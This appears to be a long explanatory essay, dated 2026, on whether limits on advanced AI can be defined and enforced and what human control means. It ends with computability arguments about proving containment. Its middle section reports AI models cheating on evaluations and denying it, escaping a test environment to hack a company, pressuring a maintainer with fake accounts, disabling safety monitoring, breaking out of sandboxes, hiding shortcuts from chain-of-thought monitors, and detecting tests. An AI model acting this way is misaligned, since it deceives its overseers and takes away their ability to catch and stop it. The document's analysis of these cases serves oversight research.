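# Whether limits on intelligent machines can be defined and enforced while humans remain in control

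## The question and the argument that limits will fail

A limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule about what machines people may build, how capable those machines may become, or what they may do. Proposals include a cap on the computation that may go into one system, a ban on particular abilities, and a waiting period before a new system may help build its successor. Many writers, some decades before such systems existed, have argued that no such rule can succeed. They say nobody could write a workable rule or enforce it, and competition would defeat any rule that a government or company tried.

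The dispute was mostly theoretical until the companies building the most capable systems began to ask for limits themselves. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work, may exceed people. The same day, Dario Amodei, chief executive of rival Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law to slow the whole industry. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports similar positions from two others. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a global pact to keep humans in control, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft sees "no path forward without regulation". David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council,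 called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford to follow but startups cannot. No new law had passed eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject.

### How a model is trained and run

A current AI system is built around a model, which consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the computation that sets these numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the model takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word). The computer then adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually follows more probable. It repeats this across an enormous body of text.

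Perplexity measures how well the model has learned to predict, and lower is better. It is the inverse of the probability that the model gives to the correct next word, averaged geometrically over a test text. A model that always gives the right word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. Developers then train the model further, so that it works through problems in a chain of thought before it answers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the company's first convincing results with this method to mid-2023 in *An Alien Mind* (2026).

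Inference, which means running a finished model to get answers or actions from it, takes far less hardware than training. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that do most AI computation). Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a cluster of only a few GPUs can then run the model. The weights of the leading openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable disk, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other file. A rule on inference therefore has to reach every small cluster that could run a copy, not just the small number of enormous, expensive sites that a rule on training has to reach.

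Lawmakers and companies can attach a limit at several points in this process. A compute threshold is a legal line set at a stated amount of training computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A capability threshold is a line set at a level of ability that a model shows in tests. A red line is a capability or act that would trigger a stop or another strong response. Other proposals depend on a model's alignment (the degree to which it pursues what its developers and users intend) or on its monitorability (how well people can tell what it is doing and why).

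All of these require someone to verify that a company or state is keeping to the limit. Inside a company, that person may be an embedded evaluator, who is an outside examiner with access like an employee's. Much of the urgency in 2026 comes from the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with little or no human involvement.

### Turing, Good, Vinge and Joy

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1951) argued that machines able to learn would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen each other's wits. Turing concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, about a country that has outlawed most machinery for fear that machines would take over.

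In a second broadcast that year, Turing mentioned turning off the power "at strategic moments". Even if that kept the machines subservient, he thought, people should feel greatly humbled as a species. The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes this remark in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) and argues that the switch would not work. He reasons that a superintelligent machine will have thought of the switch already and taken steps against it. The machine would do this even without a wish to live, because it cannot achieve the objective people gave it once it is off. Russell still considers the risks surmountable, provided that engineers stop building machines that pursue a fixed objective.

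The statistician Irving John Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described how machines might pull away from people so quickly. A machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". This follows only if each improvement is not so much harder than the last that the added difficulty cancels the gain, and Good called the explosion unquestionable without arguing for that step. The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so Good was not asking for restraint. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

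*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, quotes Good's prediction at length and turns it into an argument against limits. Vinge rejects three kinds of limit. He argues that laws against automation fail because advances bring such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Physical confinement fails because the machine would think much faster than its jailers. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the jailers' time, and within a few such years the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that also led to escape. Built-in rules of conduct fail because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals,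 and people would choose the rivals.

The case against laws is weaker than it looks. Vinge claimed that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. His reason, that someone else will get there first, assumes a competitor beyond the law's reach. If all governments banned the work, only secret programmes and private groups could continue it, and their success would depend on how easily they could be found. Vinge did not discuss this. His essay does concede that people have the freedom to set the initial conditions.

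Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, considered many of the same dangers in 2000 and came to the opposite conclusion. Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous work in robotics, genetics and nanotechnology, and cited as a precedent the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons on its own initiative, before the 1972 treaty banned them. Joy expected verification to be harder for technologies with large commercial markets, though not impossible. The proposal drew angry replies. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, by a co-founder of the transhumanist Extropy Institute, places Joy in a "centuries-old procession of theocrats, autocrats, and technocrats" hostile to knowledge. This criticism disputes the wisdom of limits but does not address whether they are feasible.

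### The four premises

None of these authors set out the whole case against limits, though Vinge came close. In full it has four premises:

1. Nobody can write a limit that both picks out the dangerous machines and allows others to check compliance.
2. Nobody could enforce even a well-written limit, either on the machines or on their makers.
3. Whoever holds back loses to whoever does not.
4. The ability to impose limits shrinks as machines improve.

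Each premise has a weak form and a strong form, and most of the evidence people offer supports the weak one. The weak forms show that limits are not straightforward: they are expensive, catch some harmless machines and miss some dangerous ones, need frequent revision, and work poorly unless rivals adopt them too. Tax law has most of these faults, and states still collect taxes. To show that limits are not feasible, someone has to establish that real governments or companies could not adopt any limit and keep it well enough and long enough to prevent the harm in question. A single workable limit would refute that claim.

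**Defining the limit.** People who want limits supply some of the best support for the first premise. In September 2025 more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel laureates, called for "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, but their statement did not specify any, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of restraint, finds it hard to translate test results into a level of risk, and even harder to use them to set red lines. OpenAI favours perplexity as a basis for thresholds, but its published figures come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, according to the Greek trade site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

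A more radical version of the argument starts from the writer Kevin Kelly's claim that intelligence has many dimensions, which makes "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase. A limit defined in those terms would then also be meaningless. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans would not count as smarter than chimpanzees.

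All this makes it doubtful that anyone can draw an exact line between dangerous and harmless machines, but a limit can work without being exact. A legislature can forbid many harmless machines to be sure of forbidding the dangerous ones. Defending the strong form of the premise would require showing that these over-broad limits fail too, either because dangerous machines would get past every one of them or because no government would accept the losses they cause.

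Vinge's argument about prisoners and Russell's about off switches are good reasons to doubt any plan to build a superintelligent machine and then contain it. Both concern a machine that already exists, so they give no reason to think that a government can't stop a company from training one, which is a matter of controlling people, buildings and chips.

Barnett lists many ways to cheat, including smuggled chips, hidden military data centres and training runs spread over small clusters. Yet Barnett considers monitoring feasible for now, because most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. If states distrusted the monitoring equipment, they could switch their chips off and let rivals inspect them. That would be very expensive, since it would also end the useful work of existing models, but the expense would not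 make it infeasible. However, Barnett notes that nobody can currently prove to a rival that every copy of a trained model is gone. The strong form of the second premise therefore holds today for any limit that relies on deletion, but it remains unproven for limits on training.

**Competition.** This premise has the most adherents, but they disagree about what follows from it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies stated that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally," in a comment quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. The employees started from much the same observation as Vinge and concluded that the US government should support an international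 effort to build the tools for slowing down together. Some signed with doubts. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

Holding back alone is a losing move, but that is little reason to think holding back together would be. To prove limits infeasible, one would have to show that no agreement among the states and companies that matter could form or last. There is some political evidence for this. When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, China called it a "Cold War tactic", in the words of the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. But an early refusal is weak evidence about what governments would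 accept after a serious accident.

A person can think one limit is infeasible and still support another. Amodei considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but in the same essay asks for speed limits in law. Anyone who claims that limits in general are infeasible therefore needs to argue this for each kind of limit.

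**Time.** Barnett gives the fullest current statement of the fourth premise, covering fifteen developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI. Barnett rates five of them almost impossible to reverse, including the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, six difficult to reverse, and four reversible. Some would only make restraint more expensive, while others could make it impossible. The signatories of the 2025 appeal for red lines also cited experts who expect human control to become "increasingly difficult" in the coming years.

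This premise fits awkwardly with the other three. An ability can shrink only if it exists, so anyone who relies on the fourth premise has to grant that some limits would work now, or would have worked recently. To conclude that limits are infeasible, they must also show that the ability has already gone or will go before governments could act. Barnett thinks nobody can show this, since the field has no clear way to recognise a point of no return, and takes that uncertainty as a reason to act early.

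Even if no single difficulty makes failure likely, several together might. Suppose, for illustration, that success takes four steps: drafting the limit correctly, enforcing it, getting the necessary rivals to join, and doing all this in time. If each step has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of complete success is 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41%. This is probably the best way to argue from difficulty to failure, but it needs real estimates and has to account for the links between the steps. In Barnett's account, if states refuse to accept international verification, untracked chips become more dangerous, restrictions on research fail, and dangerous models follow directly. An agreement that secured inspections would therefore improve several of the odds at once.

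## What it means for humans to remain in control

People who propose limits on AI usually want to keep humans in control, but they use the word "control" for at least four different abilities:

- Obedience: a machine carries out the orders people give it.
- Stopping power: people can halt a machine, in the middle of a task if necessary, and keep it halted.
- Understanding: people can tell what a machine is doing and why, well enough to notice when something is wrong.
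- Steering: a society can change course, for instance by withdrawing a technology it has come to regret or taking back decisions it had handed to machines.

Getting a machine to obey, being able to stop it and understanding it concern that particular machine and the people who run it. Steering involves a whole society, and it depends on laws, markets and rival states as much as on engineering.

Researchers do not agree on what human control means. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) collects more than thirty published definitions of the control problem and related concepts, and they conflict. The economist Joshua Gans says a control problem arises only where an AI's interests differ from those of the person who switched it on. Another definition concerns whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines.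 A perfectly loyal superintelligence would pose no problem under Gans's definition but might pose a severe one under the other.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, also distinguishes four types of control by how much they leave to the machine's judgement. His example is a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway.
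- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the hard shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger is probably looking for a toilet and pulls over at the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order. It stops at the gym, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Strict obedience gives the most dangerous result here, which is why Yampolskiy calls a machine that follows orders to the letter undesirable. But a car that guesses at intentions might drive on to the rest stop when the passenger shouted because of smoke under the bonnet, so the passenger needs some other way to make it stop.

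Yampolskiy concludes that people can have a controlling AI or stay in control themselves, but that "neither option provides control and safety". People give contradictory and malicious orders, so leaving them in charge is unsafe, and handing decisions to the machine means they are no longer in charge. This depends on a very high standard. Yampolskiy holds that anything short of complete safety is insufficient where human extinction is possible, and no human institution has ever met that standard. The types can also be combined: a car might interpret ordinary requests generously and still have an emergency brake that works literally. (Yampolskiy's broader claim, that nobody can fully control a superintelligence, rests on separate arguments about what is possible in principle.)

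### Three hard cases

Human control can weaken even when a machine only gives advice. Some researchers favour an advisory role for AI because it avoids the problem of misread orders. Suppose such a machine advises a government, and its plans always succeed, though nobody understands why. Obedience and the power to stop the machine both look secure, since ministers can stop asking for advice at any time. But the plans succeed only by the measures somebody thought to apply. If a plan to lower inflation also makes the country dependent on a single supplier, or on the adviser, people may not notice until the dependence is hard to undo. Ministers also become less able to steer, although nobody has taken any power from them, because a minister who wants to overrule advice that has never failed has to defend the decision with arguments that look weak beside the machine's record.

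A lack of understanding is not always so serious. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it works. They could compare patients who took it with patients who did not, and stop prescribing it if they saw harm. Governments often cannot make such a comparison for a national policy. A sensible limit might therefore restrict the adviser to plans that people can try on a small scale and reverse, without capping its intelligence.

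Even a perfect off switch may not keep humans in control of a machine that runs a national power grid. The machine might never resist being switched off, which would avoid Russell's worry about machines that disable their switches, but if no human crew can balance the grid without it, using the switch would cause blackouts. The operators' practical ability to stop the machine depends on trained staff, manual procedures, a simpler backup system and how recently they practised using them. All of this is expensive and looks wasteful in any year without an emergency, so a company under competitive pressure has reason to cut it. A regulator could limit this dependence by allowing a machine to run the grid only if the utility shows in regular drills that it can manage without it. The regulator could check this without measuring the machine's intelligence.

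The last case has partly happened already. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other companies met comparable standards. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Each company could stop only its own work. If a rival goes ahead with an equally dangerous system, the public bears the risk however careful the first company has been.

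One definition in Yampolskiy's collection requires that no advanced AI anywhere escape human control. That seems too strict, since even one small failure would count as a loss of control for everyone. Societies live with some crime, and they could presumably live with some uncontrolled machines, as long as none was powerful enough to stop people from responding.

Steering comes closest to what people fear losing when they talk about control of the future, and the other three abilities matter mostly because they support it. Steering is a matter of degree. A country has kept control in any useful sense if it could replace its grid controller after a week of disruption, but has lost control for practical purposes if it would first have to spend ten years training engineers.

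### Aligned but beyond control

Altman and Brockman want limits on superintelligence even if developers solve the alignment problem. They argue in one sentence of their November 2026 essay that, even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." The essay doesn't spell out the steps in between, but they can be filled in. Suppose a machine pursues what people want, but is so much more intelligent that nobody can follow its reasoning. People then cannot check its proposals before accepting them, so they can only trust or refuse. As accepting keeps turning out well, they refuse less and less often. Eventually, as in the example of the government adviser but across a whole civilisation, the machine makes most of the important decisions without ever having disobeyed anyone.

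Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman and Brockman reject even a gradual handover of control to AI. Altman compared the result to being a pet, saying, "I don't want to be a Labrador." The comparison fits because a Labrador has no say in where its family moves, even if its owner is devoted to it and it lives far better than a stray.

The best reply is that a loyal machine is not dangerous, however intelligent it becomes. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers whom Yampolskiy quotes, point out that designers decide a machine's goals, and argue that greater intelligence is not a threat as long as the machine only strives to help people achieve their own goals. Their argument can be extended. Most people want to run their own lives and countries, so a machine perfectly aligned with them would share that goal. It would explain itself as well as it could,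 leave people the decisions they wished to make, and warn them when they were becoming dependent. If so, a perfectly aligned machine that leaves people without control is close to a contradiction.

This is a strong objection to the word "perfectly", but a weaker one to the case for limits. People would have to confirm the alignment of a machine they could not understand, and if they got it wrong they might have no independent way to find out. Their wishes also conflict. They want both to govern themselves and to have a cure for cancer, and a machine that serves whichever wish they express today could undermine the one they would defend on reflection. Altman, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, says that a cure in return for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" is "a terrible sales pitch". It also matters whose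 wishes the machine serves. A machine aligned with its developer leaves the developer in control, and everyone else may be no better off than under a machine aligned with nobody.

In November 2026 Axios reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should one day surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), Amodei denied wanting people to surrender their free will. He distinguished handing governance to AI, which he opposes, from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he considers clearly desirable in many cases. He also objected to how rivals frame the choice, and accused other chief executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

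The distinction is clear at the extremes but much less so in between. Running a power grid is a task, but a society that hands over enough tasks of that size has handed over much of its government, perhaps without voting on it. Yet according to The Straits Times, Amodei favoured handing decisions to AI where lives and safety are at stake in a February 2026 interview. There may be good reasons to do so in each case, but these are also the cases in which taking control back would be hardest.

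A different objection is that people are already losing control to much weaker systems. O'Shei (2026), in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, argues that programmers are free to refuse AI coding tools only in theory, because those who refuse will lose their jobs to colleagues who outperform them by using the tools. O'Shei concludes that the situation Altman warns about has arrived. That goes too far, since a legislature could still change the rules of employment, which is what steering means. But competition can make people dependent even on machines they understand perfectly well, and a cap on intelligence would do little about that.

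Some critics doubt that the proposal contains any limit. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called the OpenAI essay a fancy way of "saying there are no limits", presumably because a limit that rises with the companies' confidence may never restrict them. Diario TI notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit would lie, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Someone who accepts the argument could fill these gaps with a firmer limit. Altman himself called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot" in a post reproduced by NDTV Profit (2026).

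On balance, the argument shows that alignment is not enough for control, at least when nobody can verify that alignment. It does not show how large a gap in intelligence between people and machines is safe, or that the gap is the best thing to limit. Rules that keep decisions reversible and backups working might protect people's ability to steer more directly.

### Whether present models keep to their limits

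Developers already set modest limits on models, such as files a model may not open or systems it may not contact. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* describes the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that Microsoft published for its own models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around its limits. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there are no results to judge.

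Other companies' models fell well short of that standard during 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each. AISI counted a shortcut as cheating if it went outside the bounds of the task or broke a stated rule. All five models cheated, and when the testers asked, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI attributes the behaviour more to how developers train and align a model than to its ability. This is mildly encouraging, because developers can change how they train models.

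The most serious cases involved real targets. In late July, OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*. The same month, during an AISI evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no harm resulted.

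Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. Confusion about what was real therefore doesn't explain the whole incident, and a model can answer correctly about a limit and still break it.

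Smaller failures of the same type occurred during ordinary work. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

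OpenAI's cases bear more directly on people's ability to stop an agent (a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision). On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two incidents in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported OpenAI's comment that this might be "benign" over-persistence, though the company had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a case where a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it read the instruction as covering them. An agent can do this without being hostile, but people who no longer receive alerts will not know when to use the off switch.

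There is also evidence of improvement. Anthropic tested several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and counted how often each used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1%, and the company's Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The twelvefold fall within one family of models is strong evidence that more capable models need not be less obedient.

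A violation rate of 3.1% is still high for an important limit. If a model faced fifty such scenarios, and its behaviour in each was independent, the chance of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.969⁵⁰, or about 79%. Anthropic built the scenarios to make violations easy, so the rate in normal use should be much lower, but companies run agents on far more than fifty tasks.

### Whether anyone can still measure it

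These results are only as good as the tests, which are getting harder to interpret. Developers rely heavily on the reasoning a model writes in its chain of thought. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model to discuss its shortcuts less, which is different from taking fewer. Google gives this as an example of why it does not normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

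Written reasoning may also become less useful without any such mistake, because newer models can do more without it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's own assessment that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. AISI has tracked a wider set of properties that help people catch a misbehaving agent, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Monitors can still examine what an agent does, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains, but actions often reveal a plan only when it is already under way.

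A separate problem is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Anthropic found something similar with tools that read a model's internal state. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge model connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice Mythos made, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

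That omission matters because, when a model suspects a test in nearly every scenario, a low average violation rate is weak evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. For example, if a model suspects a test in 96% of scenarios and breaks the rules in 3.1% of all scenarios, its violation rate in the other 4% could be anywhere from zero, if none of the violations happened there, to about 78% (0.031 ÷ 0.04), if all of them did. This range is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because the 96% and 3.1% figures come from different tests and because considering that a situation might be a test is not the same as believing it.

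*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, predicts that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how models would behave if people could not constrain them, and that models "will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not." OpenAI's own data suggest that testing has not yet become that uninformative. OpenAI found that models which reason a lot about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what most people would expect. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use. Tests can therefore make models look either better or worse than they are in real use, but comparisons between models seem to keep some of their value even where the absolute rates are unreliable.

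The fall from 39% to 3.1% is probably at least partly a real improvement, because it is large and two recent models show nearly the same rate. It remains unknown how often these models would break a limit if they were sure nobody was testing them, and Anthropic itself says that suspicion of testing makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. Nobody has yet shown that any model meets Pachocki's requirement, quoted in The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay*, that future AIs hold human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them.

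Bad test results remain more informative than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning shows that it thought the situation was simulated. Good conduct by a model that suspects a test is not comparably strong evidence of alignment, which is a problem for any rule that lets a company proceed once its model has behaved well in tests. Limits that people enforce from outside the model are less affected. When Anthropic cut off internet access for its internal evaluations, for example, it did not need to know whether the models believed they were being tested.

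## Whether any procedure can decide in advance that a machine is safe

Good test results are weak evidence of how a model will behave when it detects no monitoring. A mathematical proof of safety would not have this weakness, because it would cover every situation the machine could meet. Several writers use two theorems from the early history of computing to argue that such proofs are impossible for advanced AI. If they are right, requiring makers to prove a machine safe before running it would amount to banning advanced AI.

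### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

It can be very hard to tell whether a program will finish or run forever. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and acts only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Whether it ever acts depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open in November 2026. Nobody has found such a number below 4 × 10¹⁸, but a larger one could exist.

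The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program, together with its input, and always determines correctly in finite time whether the program will halt. Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. If there were one, called D, a programmer could use it to write a program, G, that reads the text of any program and uses D to check whether that program would halt if given its own text as input. G then runs forever if D's output is yes, and halts at once if it is no. When G is given its own text, it therefore runs forever if D's output is that G will halt, and halts if D's output is that G will run forever. D is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

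Running a program until it stops confirms that it halts, but running it cannot confirm that it never will, because a program that has run for a thousand years might still stop at the next step.

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a procedure could determine whether any given program prints "hello". A programmer could then write a program that silently runs another program X and prints "hello" once X has finished. It prints the word only if X halts, so the procedure would solve the halting problem for X. The same argument works for any property that a program doing nothing would lack. If such a program would have the property, the argument applies to the opposite property.

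Rice's theorem covers only what programs do. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that it is easy to check whether a program's description has at most 100 states. The theorem therefore does not prevent limits on a machine's size or on the hardware used to build it.

### The containment proof

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to AI. They start from a generous assumption, that someone can write a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a programming language. They then define two procedures. Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its input D, which may be as complex as the state of the world, and returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE if it would not. Control(R, D) blocks the program if Harm returns TRUE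 and lets it run otherwise. The proof that Harm cannot exist has five steps:

1. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm, which runs T on I and, when T has finished, starts a routine that harms humans.
3. HaltHarm harms humans if T halts. If T runs forever, the harmful routine never starts.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. TRUE means that T halts, and FALSE means that it does not.
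5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible.

Control depends on Harm, so it cannot exist either.

The proof is sound, but it concerns a procedure that has to judge every possible program. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program on any input, and that at least one operation available to it harms humans. They conclude that nobody can compute a solution to the containment problem. This doesn't follow for a particular machine, because being able to run any program doesn't mean that it will run the troublesome ones. A laptop with enough memory can also run any program, and so can a disciplined person with paper, pencil and eraser, according to a remark of Turing's that they quote.

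Their second result is that people may not know when superintelligence has arrived. Displaying superintelligence is a property of behaviour, so by Rice's theorem no procedure can tell for every program whether it displays superintelligence. This matters less in practice, because examiners can give a machine a fixed list of problems with a deadline and mark the answers in a finite time. A very high score would be good evidence of great ability, but a low one might only mean that the machine needed longer or was deliberately underperforming.

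Alfonseca and colleagues use "busy beavers" to show how hard such questions become in practice. A busy beaver is the machine that writes the most symbols before halting, among all simple machines with the same number of internal states. When they wrote, nobody had identified the five-state busy beaver, and they reasoned that a superintelligence would be harder to inspect than a five-state machine. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. No general method for finding busy beavers can exist, but people solved the five-state case by studying those machines.

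### The reply from Cambridge

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, makes the same point about safety by distinguishing arbitrary programs from particular ones. No procedure can judge every program, but a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is completely predictable, just as Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Engineers have also proved much larger programs correct, including an operating system.

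One example is a hospital pump that gives a painkiller on request. Its program checks a button every 15 minutes for one day, or 96 times in total. At each check, if the patient has pressed the button and the count of doses is below ten, the pump gives one dose and adds 1 to the count. The safety rule is that the program must never order more than ten doses in a day.

A short proof shows that the count can never pass 10. The count starts at 0 and rises only when it is 9 or less, and only by 1. The program always finishes because its loop runs exactly 96 times. The proof covers all 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) possible patterns of button presses, which are too many for anyone to test.

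Suppose an instruction added to the end of the pump's program makes it run program T and give fifty more doses if T halts. The pump is then safe only if T never halts, and no general method can determine whether a given program halts. A regulator could avoid the question by rejecting every pump whose program contains such an instruction. Some rejected pumps would be harmless, but hospitals would lose nothing they needed.

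### How far the reply reaches

Researchers at CSER add that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. But by 2026, much of AI agents' ordinary work consisted of writing and running new programs, so Alfonseca and colleagues' assumption looks more realistic than it did in 2021.

Pérez-Acle studies an AI that submits programs to a gatekeeper, who can read the code and must decide which ones may run. If the rule is that a program must never perform some forbidden act, watching it run will eventually catch any violation, but no method can clear every safe program. If each program has a time limit, the gatekeeper can decide by running it in a sandbox until time is up. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this, because an adversary could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, making any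 early verdict wrong.

Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% broke the safety rule. A test that covered only the first eight steps missed up to 30.2% of the violators, depending on program length, while tests of 128 steps or more missed none. These results are reassuring about accidental violations, but much less so about a machine that is trying to get past the gatekeeper.

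Even then, the gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program. A checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing forbidden is enough. The eBPF verifier, which screens extensions to the core of an operating system, already works this way. It admits only those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones. The theorems therefore leave the gatekeeper with a trade-off in which greater safety means rejecting more harmless programs. How much useful work an AI could still do under a strict list is an empirical question.

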